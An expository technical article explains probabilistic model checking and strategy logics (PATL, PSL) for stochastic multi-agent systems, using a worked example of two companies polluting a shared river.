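# Verifying strategic properties of stochastic multi-agent systems with probabilistic strategy logic

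## What is being checked, and on what kind of model?

Probabilistic strategy logics are formal languages for describing what agents can achieve when several act at once and chance affects the outcome. A statement in such a logic might be that two robots can both cross a junction safely with probability at least 0.99, or that one company can keep a river clean with probability one half whatever its neighbour does. Verifying a statement means using an algorithm to check whether it is true of a given mathematical model.

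The general technique is model checking, which *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) defines as an automated method that takes a finite-state model and a formal property and systematically checks whether the property holds in the model, or in a particular state of it. The name comes from logic, where a structure in which a formula is true is called a "model" of that formula. Testing and simulation try only some of a system's possible behaviours, whereas model checking covers all the behaviours in the model. A positive answer is therefore a proof, and a negative answer normally comes with a counterexample that an engineer can replay. Baier and Katoen report that model checking found five previously unknown errors in one module of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, and that a bug identical to one it had exposed was missed in testing and caused a deadlock during flight.

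The proof applies only to the model, so if the engineer has described the system's behaviour incorrectly, the result may not hold for the real system.

Classical model checking mostly checks yes-or-no properties, such as whether a program can ever deadlock. When the model includes randomness, a property usually also contains a number, such as a requirement that the chance of a server taking more than a second to respond is at most 0.02. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the field to the 1980s, when researchers devised algorithms for computing the probability that a randomised program meets a specification in temporal logic. They mainly wanted to verify randomised algorithms, which is hard to do by hand when several processes run concurrently. Later applications included network protocols, security and robotics. In security work, the simplest approach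 is to treat the attacker as a single decision-maker facing a partly random system; one early study generated optimal attacks on bank PINs this way. But a network also has a defender with its own choices and aims, and modelling those requires more than one agent.

### The system

A stochastic multi-agent system has finite sets of states, agents and actions. At each step, every agent simultaneously picks an action, and these picks form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The transition function δ gives the probability δ(s, a)(s′) of moving from state s to state s′ when the agents play a. For any fixed s and a, these probabilities sum to 1 over all s′. A labelling lists the atomic propositions (basic facts such as "the water quality is low") that are true in each state.

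*Probabilistic Strategy Logic* (Aminof, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) uses essentially this definition, and later work extends it. *Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability* (Mu, Motamed and colleagues, 2024) gives each agent an observation function, so an agent may see only part of the current state. Without such a function, every agent sees all of it.

Two older models are special cases. With no agents, each state has a probability distribution over successors, and the system is a Markov chain. With one agent, it is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent picks actions and the next state is drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the action. Aminof and colleagues point out that the general model also covers repeated games and the stochastic games of game theory. The one difference is that players in a standard stochastic game collect rewards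 at the states they pass through, whereas an agent's goal here is a temporal formula that each run of the system either satisfies or does not.

The agents move simultaneously, so no agent can wait to see what another does in the current step and then respond. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, any predictable choice loses to an opponent who has worked it out, so a player may do better by randomising.

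### A river and two companies

*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that illustrates most of what follows. Two companies share a river. At every step, each company either treats its wastewater before releasing it (action t) or discharges it untreated (action d). The system has three states, for low, normal and high water quality. The proposition *low* is true only in the low state, and *high* only in the high state. The normal state has no proposition of its own, so a formula has to describe it as ¬low ∧ ¬high, "not low and not high".

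The transition function can be written as a table. The two joint actions in which one company treats and the other discharges share a column, because the transitions don't depend on which company does which.

| Current state | Both treat | One treats, one discharges | Both discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high 0.75, normal 0.25 | normal |
| normal | high | high 0.5, low 0.5 | low |
| low | normal | low 0.75, normal 0.25 | low |

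An entry without a number has probability 1. Joint treatment raises the water quality by one level, and joint discharge lowers it by one. Berthon and colleagues' description doesn't cover the ends of the scale, but the loops in their diagram show that high quality is certain to stay high when both companies treat, and low quality is certain to stay low when both discharge.

The river never stays normal for two steps in a row, because every entry in the middle row of the table leads to high or low. It also never moves directly between high and low, so a high river takes at least two steps to become low, passing through normal.

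The river example also shows that MDPs and Markov chains are special cases of the general model. If the second company is known to always discharge, only the first company has a decision to make, and the system becomes an MDP. From the normal state, for instance, treating leads to high or low with equal probability, while discharging always leads to low. If the first company also commits to a strategy, no choices remain and the system becomes a Markov chain.

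In practice, people estimate probabilities like 0.75 from data, and the estimates may be off. Berthon and colleagues mention that weather centres often publish different rain probabilities for the same region and time. They use the river to study this problem, as did Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2025) in *Robust Strategies for Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems*. In that paper, a lone treater lifts the river from normal to high with probability 0.5 + x and keeps it high with probability 0.75 − x, for an unknown x between 0 and 0.25. The table above is the case x = 0, in which every probability is known exactly.

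### Histories and strategies

A run, or path, is an infinite sequence of states that the system can produce, such as normal, high, high, normal, low and so on. A history is a finite initial piece of a run, made up of the states visited so far.

Definitions differ on whether a history includes actions. Aminof and colleagues record only the states, while Mu and colleagues also record the joint action taken at each step. In the river example, if the first company treats while the water is high and the water stays high, the second company may have treated as well, or it may have discharged and the water stayed high by chance. The states are the same in both cases, so the first company can tell which happened only if it remembers actions.

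A strategy is a rule that gives an agent a probability distribution over its actions after every possible history, including histories the strategy is meant to avoid.

Most of the positive results in this area concern a much smaller class. A strategy is memoryless if it depends only on the current state, so that any two histories ending in the same state lead to the same distribution over actions. It may still randomise. A strategy is deterministic if it always picks one action with probability 1. The two properties are independent of each other, and the river has examples of every combination:

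- "Treat when the water is low or normal, discharge when it is high" is memoryless and deterministic.
- "Treat with probability 0.9 when the water is low, and toss a fair coin otherwise" is memoryless but randomised.
- "Treat until the river has been high twice in a row, then discharge for ever" is deterministic but needs memory, since it prescribes different actions for the same high water depending on what came before.
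- "Treat until the river has been high twice in a row, then toss a fair coin at every step" needs memory and randomises too.

Memoryless strategies are attractive partly because they are easy to write down. A company has two actions and the river has three states, so a company's memoryless strategy is three numbers between 0 and 1, the probabilities of treating in low, normal and high water. If the strategy is also deterministic, each number is 0 or 1, and there are only 2³ = 8 possibilities. A strategy with unlimited memory may need a separate entry for each of infinitely many histories.

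A strategy profile is a choice of one strategy for every agent. With two companies and memoryless strategies, a profile consists of six numbers, and 64 such profiles are deterministic. Agents randomise independently, so if each company treats with probability 0.5 in normal water, both treat with probability 0.25, both discharge with probability 0.25, and only one treats with probability 0.5.

Once every agent has a strategy, chance alone determines which run occurs, and each set of runs that a temporal formula can describe has a definite probability. If the strategies are memoryless, a Markov chain on the original states generates the runs. Deterministic strategies do not remove the randomness, so the water quality still fluctuates even if one company always treats and the other always discharges.

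### Goals in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can help express what the companies, or a regulator, might want. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. It describes single infinite runs, using formulas that combine atomic propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "implies" (→) and a few operators that refer to time.

The two basic temporal operators are X ("next") and U ("until"). A run s₀ s₁ s₂ … satisfies X φ if s₁ s₂ s₃ …, the same run from one step later, satisfies φ. It satisfies φ U ψ if, for some k ≥ 0, the run from s_k onwards satisfies ψ and the run from each earlier position onwards satisfies φ. F φ ("eventually φ") is short for true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") is short for ¬F ¬φ, meaning that there is no position at which φ fails.

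For the river this gives formulas such as these:

| Formula | It holds on a run when |
|---|---|
| X high | the water is high at the next step |
| F low | the water is low now or at some later step |
| G ¬low | the water is never low |
| G F high | the water is high again and again, infinitely often |
| F G high | from some step onwards the water stays high for good |
| G (low → F high) | every spell of low water ends, sooner or later, in high water |

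The order of the operators matters. A river that alternates forever between normal and high water satisfies G F high, because high water always returns, but it doesn't satisfy F G high, because the water never stays high.

Some formulas hold on every run of the system. For example, the earlier remark that normal water never lasts for two steps is written G ((¬low ∧ ¬high) → X (low ∨ high)), and no strategy of either company can make it false. Most formulas, however, depend on what the companies do and on chance.

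One goal is worth following in detail: no low water until the river has been high twice in a row. In symbols it is

¬low U (high ∧ X high).

The part in brackets holds at a position if the water is high there and at the next step. The part before U rules out low water at any earlier position. The examples below show whether some runs starting from normal satisfy the formula.

A run that begins normal, high, high satisfies the goal with k = 1, even if the river later drops to low and stays there. A run that begins normal, high, normal, high, high satisfies it with k = 3, because the goal allows a drop back to normal. A run that begins normal, low fails, however clean the water becomes later.

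A run that alternates between normal and high water forever never reaches low water, but it still fails the goal, because "until" requires two consecutive highs to occur eventually. Reasonable-looking strategies can produce this run. If both companies treat in normal water and discharge in high water, a river that starts at normal follows this run with probability 1, so the goal has probability 0.

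### The questions

An LTL formula is true or false of a single run. Its probability under a strategy profile is the probability that the profile generates a run on which the formula holds. If two companies always treat, they reach the goal above from normal water in two steps with probability 1. If both always discharge, the probability is 0, because the river is low after one step.

Given a complete profile, the problem is to calculate a number. Harder problems leave some of the strategies open, such as whether the first company has a strategy that makes the goal likely against every strategy of the second, or whether there is a pair of strategies from which neither company would want to deviate. Aminof and colleagues define the model-checking problem in a form that covers all of these. Given a system, a state and a sentence of the logic, the problem is to decide whether the sentence is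 true in that state. A sentence is a formula in which "for some strategy" or "for every strategy" introduces each strategy mentioned, so its truth depends only on the system.

For one company acting alone, a lower bound can be worked out by hand. Berthon and colleagues remark that a company can secure a probability of at least 0.375 of good water within two time steps by treating. This matches the probability of the run normal, high, high when the neighbour discharges both times, which is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. If the neighbour sometimes treats, the probability can only rise. That run also satisfies ¬low U (high ∧ X high), so always treating achieves the goal with probability at least 0.375. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the river can also go from high to normal and back any number of times before the goal is met, without ever being low. It remains to check whether the total exceeds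 one half and whether another strategy would do better.

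## How does a memoryless strategy profile produce a Markov chain?

When the river is normal, each company's strategy gives it some probability of treating. The probability of high water at the next step is a sum over the four possible joint actions. Each term is the probability that the companies play that joint action, multiplied by the probability that it leads to high water. Calculating the transition probability this way for every pair of states gives a Markov chain.

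In symbols, let ρ be a profile of memoryless strategies, and let ρᵢ(v)(aᵢ) be the probability that agent i plays aᵢ in state v. The agents randomise independently, so the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) has probability

ρ(v)(a) = ρ₁(v)(a₁) × … × ρₙ(v)(aₙ).

A team with a shared source of random numbers could produce joint distributions that do not factor in this way. The probability of moving from v to w is the average of the transition function over all joint actions, weighted by these products:

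p(v, w) = Σₐ ρ(v)(a) · δ(v, a)(w).

For a fixed v, these numbers sum to 1 over all w, because each δ(v, a) sums to 1 over w and ρ(v)(a) sums to 1 over a.

A Markov chain needs one probability distribution over next states for each current state, so that every row of its matrix sums to 1. *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* instead defines a chain with a single distribution over pairs of states, which would make all the entries of the matrix together sum to 1, whereas the entries of a three-state chain sum to 3. Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2023) repeat the error in *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments*. The error is harmless in both papers because the chains they build have rows that sum to 1. Berthon and colleagues give the correct definition, as do Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám (2025) in *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)*.

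### The river's matrix

Let the first company treat with probability x and the second with probability y. This x is a company's choice, unrelated to the unknown error in the uncertain version of the river. The table lists the four joint actions, their probabilities, and the chance that each joint action raises the water quality or keeps it high.

| Joint action | Probability | normal → high | high → high | low → normal |
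|---|---|---|---|---|
| both treat | xy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| only the first treats | x(1 − y) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| only the second treats | (1 − x)y | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| both discharge | (1 − x)(1 − y) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exactly one company treats with probability x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y = x + y − 2xy. Normal water therefore becomes high with probability xy + 0.5(x + y − 2xy), which simplifies to (x + y)/2. The same calculation for the other two columns, with the remaining probability going to the only other possible successor, completes the matrix:

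| From | to low | to normal | to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 1 − 0.25(x + y) − 0.5xy | 0.25(x + y) + 0.5xy | 0 |
| normal | 1 − (x + y)/2 | 0 | (x + y)/2 |
| high | 0 | 1 − 0.75(x + y) + 0.5xy | 0.75(x + y) − 0.5xy |

Each row has its own x and y, so the whole matrix depends on the profile's six numbers. If both companies toss a fair coin in every state, all six are 1/2 and the matrix becomes:

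| From | to low | to normal | to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| normal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| high | 0 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

In every system, each entry p(v, w) of the general matrix is a polynomial in the strategy probabilities, because it is a sum of terms that each multiply a fixed number from the transition function by one probability for each agent. The polynomial has degree at most n for n agents, and it is linear in one agent's probabilities if the other agents' strategies stay fixed. The number of terms grows quickly as agents are added. Ten agents with two actions each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint actions, and any of them may contribute to an entry.

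The xy terms show how the companies' efforts interact. In normal water these terms cancel, so only the sum x + y matters. In high water, the river stays high with probability 0.75 if one company always treats and the other never does (x = 1, y = 0), but only 0.625 if each tosses a coin (x = y = 0.5). Tossing coins works better in low water, where it raises the river with probability 0.375 instead of 0.25, because a second treater adds a lot there and the two companies sometimes treat together.

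When the strategies are deterministic, only one joint action has positive probability in each state, so each row of the chain's transition matrix is the distribution that the transition function gives for that state and joint action.

### Why histories with the same last state can merge

When strategies use memory, the chance of the next state can depend on the whole history. A Markov chain still describes the process, but its states are histories. From a history h, this chain moves to the longer history hw with probability

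p(h, hw) = Σₐ ρ(h)(a) · δ(last(h), a)(w),

where last(h) is the last state of h, and it cannot move to any history that is not a one-step extension of h. Histories only get longer, so the chain never returns to a state, and it has infinitely many of them. When both companies randomise, every river state has two possible successors. There are then 2ⁿ histories of n steps from normal water, which is more than a million for n = 20.

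If the profile is memoryless, the system's own states are enough. The proof is short. Take two histories g and h that both end in v. The strategies depend only on the last state, so ρ(g) = ρ(h) = ρ(v). For any next state w, the sums that define p(g, gw) and p(h, hw) therefore contain exactly the same terms, and both equal p(v, w). The argument applies again at each later step. Starting from either history, the system continues through w₁, w₂, …, wₖ with probability

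p(v, w₁) · p(w₁, w₂) · … · p(wₖ₋₁, wₖ),

which is also the probability that the finite chain follows these states from v. Replacing each history by its last state therefore leaves the probability of every finite continuation unchanged. Abu Radi, Kupferman and Leshkowitz (2022), in *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism*, use this projection onto last states for MDPs, and it works in the same way for several agents because ρ(v) is already a distribution over joint actions.

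Histories that merge have the same distribution over what happens next, but they need not have been equally likely. For example, when the companies toss coins and the river starts normal, its first two states are "normal, high" with probability 0.5, and its first four are "normal, high, high, high" with probability 0.5 × 0.625², or about 0.195.

### From single steps to infinite runs

The square of the matrix gives the distribution of the state after two steps, and higher powers give the distributions at later times. If the companies toss coins, a river that starts normal has probability 0.3125 of being low after two steps, 0.375 of being normal and 0.3125 of being high. But each distribution describes a single moment, while a goal such as G F high concerns an entire infinite run. Assigning a probability to each run doesn't help either, because these probabilities are usually all 0. For example,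 the run that stays high forever has probability 0 here because 0.625ⁿ tends to 0 as n grows.

The standard solution is to assign probabilities to sets of runs, starting with cylinder sets. The cylinder set of a history v₀ v₁ … vₙ contains all the infinite runs that begin with that history. If the system starts in v₀, the set has probability

p(v₀, v₁) · p(v₁, v₂) · … · p(vₙ₋₁, vₙ),

or 1 if n = 0. The coin-tossing river, starting from normal, gives the cylinder set of normal, high, high a probability of 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.3125.

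These values determine the probability of every set that can be built from cylinder sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem of 1950 guarantees that exactly one such assignment of probabilities exists. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) proves the theorem in the proof assistant Lean, where a computer checks every step. The theorem also covers strategies with unlimited memory, because it allows the distribution of each new state to depend on the whole history.

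The main step in the proof is to show that if a sequence of sets of runs, each depending on only finitely many steps, shrinks to the empty set, then their probabilities shrink to 0. Marion proves this by contradiction for very general state spaces, assuming that the probabilities stay above some positive number and then constructing, one state at a time, a run that belongs to every set in the sequence. The argument is shorter for a system with finitely many states, because nested non-empty sets of this kind always have a run in common. A sequence that shrinks to the empty set must therefore reach it after finitely many stages.

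For every LTL formula, the set of runs that satisfy it has a probability under this scheme. Whether a run satisfies an atomic proposition depends only on its first state. Negation corresponds to taking the complement of a set, "and" corresponds to intersection, and X shifts the condition by one step. The set of runs that satisfy φ U ψ is a countable union, with one set for each position k at which ψ might first become true.

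The goal ¬low U (high ∧ X high) makes a good example. Starting from normal, the river may return to normal any number of times before it is high twice in a row. Each number of returns corresponds to one cylinder set, and no run belongs to two of them. With coin-tossing companies, each return has probability 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.1875, so the total is

0.3125 × (1 + 0.1875 + 0.1875² + …) = 0.3125 / 0.8125 = 5/13,

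or about 0.385.

The history chain and the finite chain give every cylinder set the same probability, so by the uniqueness part of the theorem, merging does not change the probability of any LTL formula.

### Strategies with finite memory

Merging fails when strategies use memory, because two histories that end in the same state can have different futures. Suppose the first company follows the earlier strategy "treat until the river has been high twice in a row, then discharge for ever", and the second company always discharges. After the history normal, high, the first company treats, and the river stays high with probability 0.75. After normal, high, high, it discharges, and the river is certain to become normal.

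A finite chain is still possible, because the first company does not need to remember the whole history. It needs only three memory states, or modes:

- Mode A: the river has not yet been high twice in a row, and it was not high at the previous step.
- Mode B: the river has not yet been high twice in a row, but it was high at the previous step.
- Mode C: the river was high twice in a row at some earlier point.

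The company starts in mode A. Its action depends on its mode and the current state, and an update function η then gives its next mode. The states of the chain are pairs of a system state and a mode, with transition probabilities

p((v, m), (w, m′)) = Σₐ ρ(v, m)(a) · δ(v, a)(w) if m′ = η(m, v), and 0 otherwise.

For the river, starting from normal water in mode A, this gives:

| Current pair | First company | Next pair |
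|---|---|---|
| normal, A | treats | (high, A) 0.5, (low, A) 0.5 |
| low, A | treats | (low, A) 0.75, (normal, A) 0.25 |
| high, A | treats | (high, B) 0.75, (normal, B) 0.25 |
| normal, B | treats | (high, A) 0.5, (low, A) 0.5 |
| high, B | discharges | (normal, C) 1 |
| normal, C | discharges | (low, C) 1 |
| low, C | discharges | (low, C) 1 |

Three states and three modes give nine pairs, but the process can reach only seven. Low water in mode B is unreachable because the river never drops directly from high to low. High water in mode C is also unreachable because once mode C begins, both companies keep discharging and the water level never rises again.

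If several agents have memory, each state of the chain has to include all their modes. Gerlach and colleagues do this for turn-based games by combining the agents' memories into a single product memory, and the same product works for simultaneous moves. The number of state-memory pairs is at most the number of system states times the number of modes of each agent, so with three system states and two companies with three modes each, there are at most 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 pairs.

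An agent may also update its memory at random. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2014), which studies MDPs whose decision-maker sees only part of the state, gives a formula for this case. After the agent picks an action and the system moves, the agent draws its new mode from a distribution that depends on the old mode, the action and its new observation. Each term of the sum therefore has one more factor, the probability of the new mode. Since the new mode can depend on the action, the agent can also remember what it did.

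Berthon and colleagues prove that modes can reproduce any strategy that depends only on the last k states, but that no single k is enough to reproduce every strategy with finitely many modes. In the river strategy, for example, once the water has been low for k steps, the last k states are the same whether or not the river was ever high twice in a row, yet the company must treat in one case and discharge in the other.

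### Agents that cannot tell some states apart

So far each company has seen the exact state of the river. Suppose instead that the first company has a sensor that detects only whether the water is low. The company then cannot tell normal water from high water, so it cannot carry out a memoryless strategy that treats in one and discharges in the other.

A uniform strategy avoids this problem by giving the same distribution over actions in any two states that the agent cannot distinguish. Belardinelli and colleagues write v ∼ᵢ w when agent i cannot tell v from w, and require σᵢ(v) = σᵢ(w) in that case. They also require the agent to have the same available actions in both states, since otherwise it could tell the states apart by their actions. Berthon and colleagues note that this is equivalent to using an observation function that gives both states the same observation.

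Uniformity adds equations between the strategy probabilities, but the chain is constructed in the same way. With the cheap sensor, the first company's x in the normal row must equal its x in the high row, so the company chooses two probabilities instead of three and has four deterministic strategies instead of eight. Every entry of the matrix is still a polynomial. *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* can therefore handle agents with partial observation by adding these equations to the conditions that every strategy must satisfy.

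Memory can sometimes make up for a poor sensor. If the sensor shows low water and then stops showing it, the company can infer that the river is now normal, because it never goes straight from low to high.

### Fixing the strategies of only some agents

Questions about coalitions usually fix the strategies of one group and leave the other agents free. The same averaging works, but only over the coalition's actions. If the coalition C plays the memoryless profile σ, and b is a joint action of everyone else, the new transition probabilities are

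δ_σ(v, b)(w) = Σ_c σ(v)(c) · δ(v, (c, b))(w),

where c ranges over the coalition's joint actions. If only one other agent remains, the result is an MDP.

For the river, suppose that the first company tosses a fair coin in every state. Setting x = 1/2 and y = 1 or 0 in the general matrix gives the second company's MDP:

| Current state | Second company treats | Second company discharges |
|---|---|---|
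| high | high 0.875, normal 0.125 | high 0.375, normal 0.625 |
| normal | high 0.75, low 0.25 | high 0.25, low 0.75 |
| low | normal 0.625, low 0.375 | normal 0.125, low 0.875 |

The second company can still use any strategy, including one with unlimited memory. If it randomises, the distribution of the next state is a weighted average of the two columns. If it tosses a fair coin too, averaging the columns equally gives the earlier matrix, in which high water stays high with probability 0.625.

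When several agents remain outside the coalition, one can treat them as a single opponent who chooses all their actions. Once the coalition has committed to its strategies, this gives them no extra power, even though a single opponent can coordinate its random choices and separate agents cannot. Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team*. The opponents face an MDP, in which some deterministic strategy is always as good as any randomised one. A deterministic strategy specifies a single joint action after each history, so each opponent can play its own part without shared randomness. For LTL goals the best strategy may need memory, but Abu Radi and colleagues recall that some deterministic strategy with finite memory is always optimal.

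Belardinelli and colleagues' model-checking algorithm uses this merger. It guesses a deterministic uniform strategy for the coalition, removes the transitions that the strategy rules out, merges the remaining agents into one opponent and checks the resulting MDP. The coalition's strategy has to be uniform, but the merged opponent sees the full state. If each opponent also had only its own limited observations, the merger could overstate the opponents' power, because an opponent might not know enough to choose its part of the joint action.

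## How do the logics state what a coalition can achieve?

When the water level is normal, one company can give the river at least an even chance of being high at the next step, whatever its neighbour does. LTL can express the goal, X high, but not who is trying to achieve it or how likely they can make that outcome. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can also specify the agents, and its probabilistic version, PATL, can specify the probability as well. Probabilistic Strategy Logic (PSL) also names strategies, so one formula can mention the same strategy several times.

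### Coalitions without chance

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced the operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, where the coalition C is any set of agents. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ is true in a state if the members of C have strategies such that ψ holds on every run those strategies allow. Older branching-time logics could only require a goal on all runs (∀) or on some run (∃), and both are special cases of the new operator. The empty coalition controls nothing, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ is equivalent to ∀, and the operator is equivalent to ∃ when C contains all the agents.

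Alur and colleagues illustrate the difference with a shared-memory protocol in which no processor should ever be permanently blocked from a memory cell. An older specification used ∃F read to require that, at every point, some run lets processor a eventually read the cell. This only guarantees that all the processors together could arrange for a to read. Replacing ∃F read with ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read requires that a be able to get access even if the other processors work against it.

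ATL assumes that the joint action determines the next state. To model the river in ATL, one could treat chance as a third agent that may choose the worst possible outcome. Together, the two companies can then ensure X high from normal water. Neither can do so alone, because chance could send the river to low water instead. ATL therefore does not distinguish a company that can secure an even chance of high water from one that can secure no chance of it.

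### Adding a probability

Chen and Lu (2007), in *Probabilistic Alternating-Time Temporal Logic and Model Checking Algorithm*, attached a numerical bound to the coalition operator. PATL has state formulas φ, which are true or false in a state, and path formulas ψ, which are true or false of a run. They can take these forms:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩⋈d ψ

ψ ::= X φ | φ U φ | φ R φ

Here p is an atomic proposition, d is a rational number from 0 to 1, and ⋈ stands for ≤, <, > or ≥. The operator R ("release") makes up for the missing negation of path formulas, since φ₁ R φ₂ means ¬(¬φ₁ U ¬φ₂). "Always φ" is written false R φ. Chen and Lu also allowed the bound "= d". According to *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024), later work dropped this bound partly because its semantics has a problem and partly because it is hard to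 check.

The main clause of the semantics has two quantifiers. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥d ψ is true in state s if

there are strategies for the agents in C such that, for all strategies of the other agents, a random run from s satisfies ψ with probability at least d.

Normal water becomes high with probability (x + y)/2 if the companies treat with probabilities x and y, as shown in the previous section. This formula is enough to evaluate ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥0.5 X high at normal for every coalition C. Agents in C choose their probabilities to raise x + y, and agents outside C may choose theirs to lower it.

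| Coalition | Guaranteed probability of high water | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥0.5 X high | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩>0.5 X high |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither company | 0 | false | false |
| first company only | 0.5 | true | false |
| second company only | 0.5 | true | false |
| both companies | 1 | true | true |

Berthon and colleagues give the same answers for the third column. If a lone company treats with any probability below 1, a neighbour can bring the chance of high water below 0.5 by discharging.

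The last two columns show that the difference between ≥ and > matters. Chen and Lu's algorithm treats ≥ as >. In some games with simultaneous moves, as they argue, a coalition can come as close as it likes to the best probability without reaching it. But a lone company does reach 0.5 here, so their rule would wrongly make the formula false for it.

The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≤d ψ means that C can keep the probability of ψ at or below d, not that C can achieve at most d. At normal, ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩≤0.5 X high is true because both companies could discharge, even though they could also make high water certain. The formula for "C cannot guarantee more than d" is ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩>d ψ. In an example about hiring, Belardinelli and colleagues gloss a formula with the bound ≤ 1/4 as if it limited what the coalition can ensure. Under their semantics, it means that the coalition can keep the candidate's chance of selection at or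 below 1/4.

### Longer goals and nested operators

A PATL path formula contains only one temporal operator of its own. PATL*, which Chen and Lu defined in the same paper, allows any LTL combination of temporal operators after the coalition operator. The goal "high at each of the next two steps" uses two temporal operators, so it is written in PATL* as X (high ∧ X high). From normal water, the highest probability that one company can guarantee for this goal is the 0.375 found earlier.

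PATL can put a second coalition operator inside the first, as in

⟨⟨1⟩⟩≥0.5 X (⟨⟨1⟩⟩≥0.75 X high).

Evaluation starts with the inner formula, which is true only in high water, where the first company can keep the river high with probability 0.75 by treating. The outer formula therefore has the same truth value as ⟨⟨1⟩⟩≥0.5 X high, which is true at normal. The nested formula sets a separate threshold for each step, so it doesn't guarantee two high steps with probability 0.5 or 0.75.

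*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead uses a version of PATL whose "until" has a time bound k, so the goal must be reached within k steps. For example, one company starting from low water can guarantee high water within two steps with probability only 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

### Why the opponents choose last

The order of the quantifiers means that the coalition commits first and the other agents reply. Alur and colleagues describe this for ATL as a game in which, at each round, a protagonist picks the coalition's moves and an antagonist then picks everyone else's. The agents actually act simultaneously, but the definition has the opponents move last because a guarantee must hold against every possible behaviour, including that of an opponent who has guessed the coalition's plan.

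Rock-paper-scissors shows the problem with letting the coalition choose its strategy after its opponents. Suppose that both players must use deterministic strategies, and the coalition is the first player. For every move of the second player, the first has a reply that wins with probability 1, so it would count as able to guarantee a win. But it can't do this in the game, because the right reply depends on a move that it can't see. If the coalition chooses first, as in PATL, its guaranteed probability of winning is 0, since every fixed move loses to some reply.

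If the players may randomise, the first player can choose each move with probability 1/3 and win with probability 1/3 against every opponent. Because the first player commits to this strategy, the opponent's reply may depend on its probabilities, but not on the move drawn. The definitions of PATL leave some doubt about whether the members of a coalition may correlate their random choices.

Negation swaps the quantifiers, so ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥d ψ means that for every choice of strategies by C, the other agents have a reply that brings the probability of ψ below d. The reply can depend on what C chose, so the others need not have a single strategy that works against every choice. For example, in the deterministic version of the game, the first player can't guarantee a win, but the second can't guarantee avoiding a loss.

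Many papers write ⟦C⟧ for the dual of ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, but its meaning varies. Belardinelli and colleagues define ⟦C⟧≥0.3 ψ as ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥0.3 ¬ψ, which means that whatever C does, the other agents can respond so that ψ has a probability above 0.7. In a related logic, Zhang and colleagues use the same symbols to require a probability of only 0.3 or more.

### Naming the strategies

Each coalition operator in PATL makes a fresh choice of strategies. At normal, the formula

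⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩≥1 X high ∧ ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩≥1 X low

is true, because the companies can ensure either outcome, though obviously not both at once. PATL has no way to require that the same strategies serve two goals. It can also compare a probability only with a constant, never with another probability.

PSL removes both limits. Aminof and colleagues based it on Strategy Logic, an older logic for deterministic systems in which formulas have variables that stand for strategies. PSL has three kinds of expression:

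| Expression | Permitted forms | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| history formula φ | p, ¬φ, φ ∨ φ, ∃x.φ, τ ≤ τ | true or false after a history |
| arithmetic term τ | c, τ⁻¹, τ − τ, τ + τ, τ × τ, P_β(ψ) | a number after a history |
| path formula ψ | φ, ¬ψ, ψ ∨ ψ, X ψ, ψ U ψ | true or false at a position on a run |

Here x is a strategy variable and c is a rational constant. The formula ∀x.φ, read "for every strategy x, φ", is short for ¬∃x.¬φ. If all strategies are memoryless, only the last state of a history matters, so one can call the history formulas state formulas.

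The subscript β in P_β(ψ) is a binding, which assigns a strategy variable to each agent. The valuation ν assigns each variable its current strategy, so β and ν together determine a complete strategy profile. In the river example, let P[x₁, x₂](ψ) mean P_β(ψ) with x₁ bound to the first company and x₂ to the second. The variables x₁ and x₂ stand for whole strategies, whereas x and y are single treatment probabilities.

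Two agents can share a variable. In P[x₁, x₁](X high), both companies follow the same rule but randomize independently. If the rule is to treat normal water with probability 0.3, normal water becomes high with probability (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3.

### What a PSL formula means

For a given system, valuation ν and history h, the truth of a history formula follows from these clauses:

- An atomic proposition p is true if it belongs to the label of the last state of h.
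- Negation and "or" have their usual meanings.
- ∃x.φ is true if there is a strategy σ such that φ is true when x stands for σ.
- τ₁ ≤ τ₂ is true if the number τ₁ is at most the number τ₂, with an exception for division by zero.

Constants, sums, differences, products and inverses have their ordinary values. The value of P_β(ψ) is the probability that a run continuing h under the profile determined by β and ν satisfies ψ from the end of h onwards.

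Path formulas follow the rules of LTL, plus a rule that a history formula φ holds at position i of a run if φ is true after the history of states up to i. This rule lets quantifiers and probabilities appear inside a temporal goal.

*Probabilistic Strategy Logic* has a small slip in its clause for P_β(ψ). The clause evaluates ψ at position 1 of the run, which, read literally, is the first state of the history instead of the last. These are the same if the history is a single state, but they can differ in a nested formula, and X would then refer to a state the system has already passed through. The wording above starts from the end of h, which is clearly the intended meaning.

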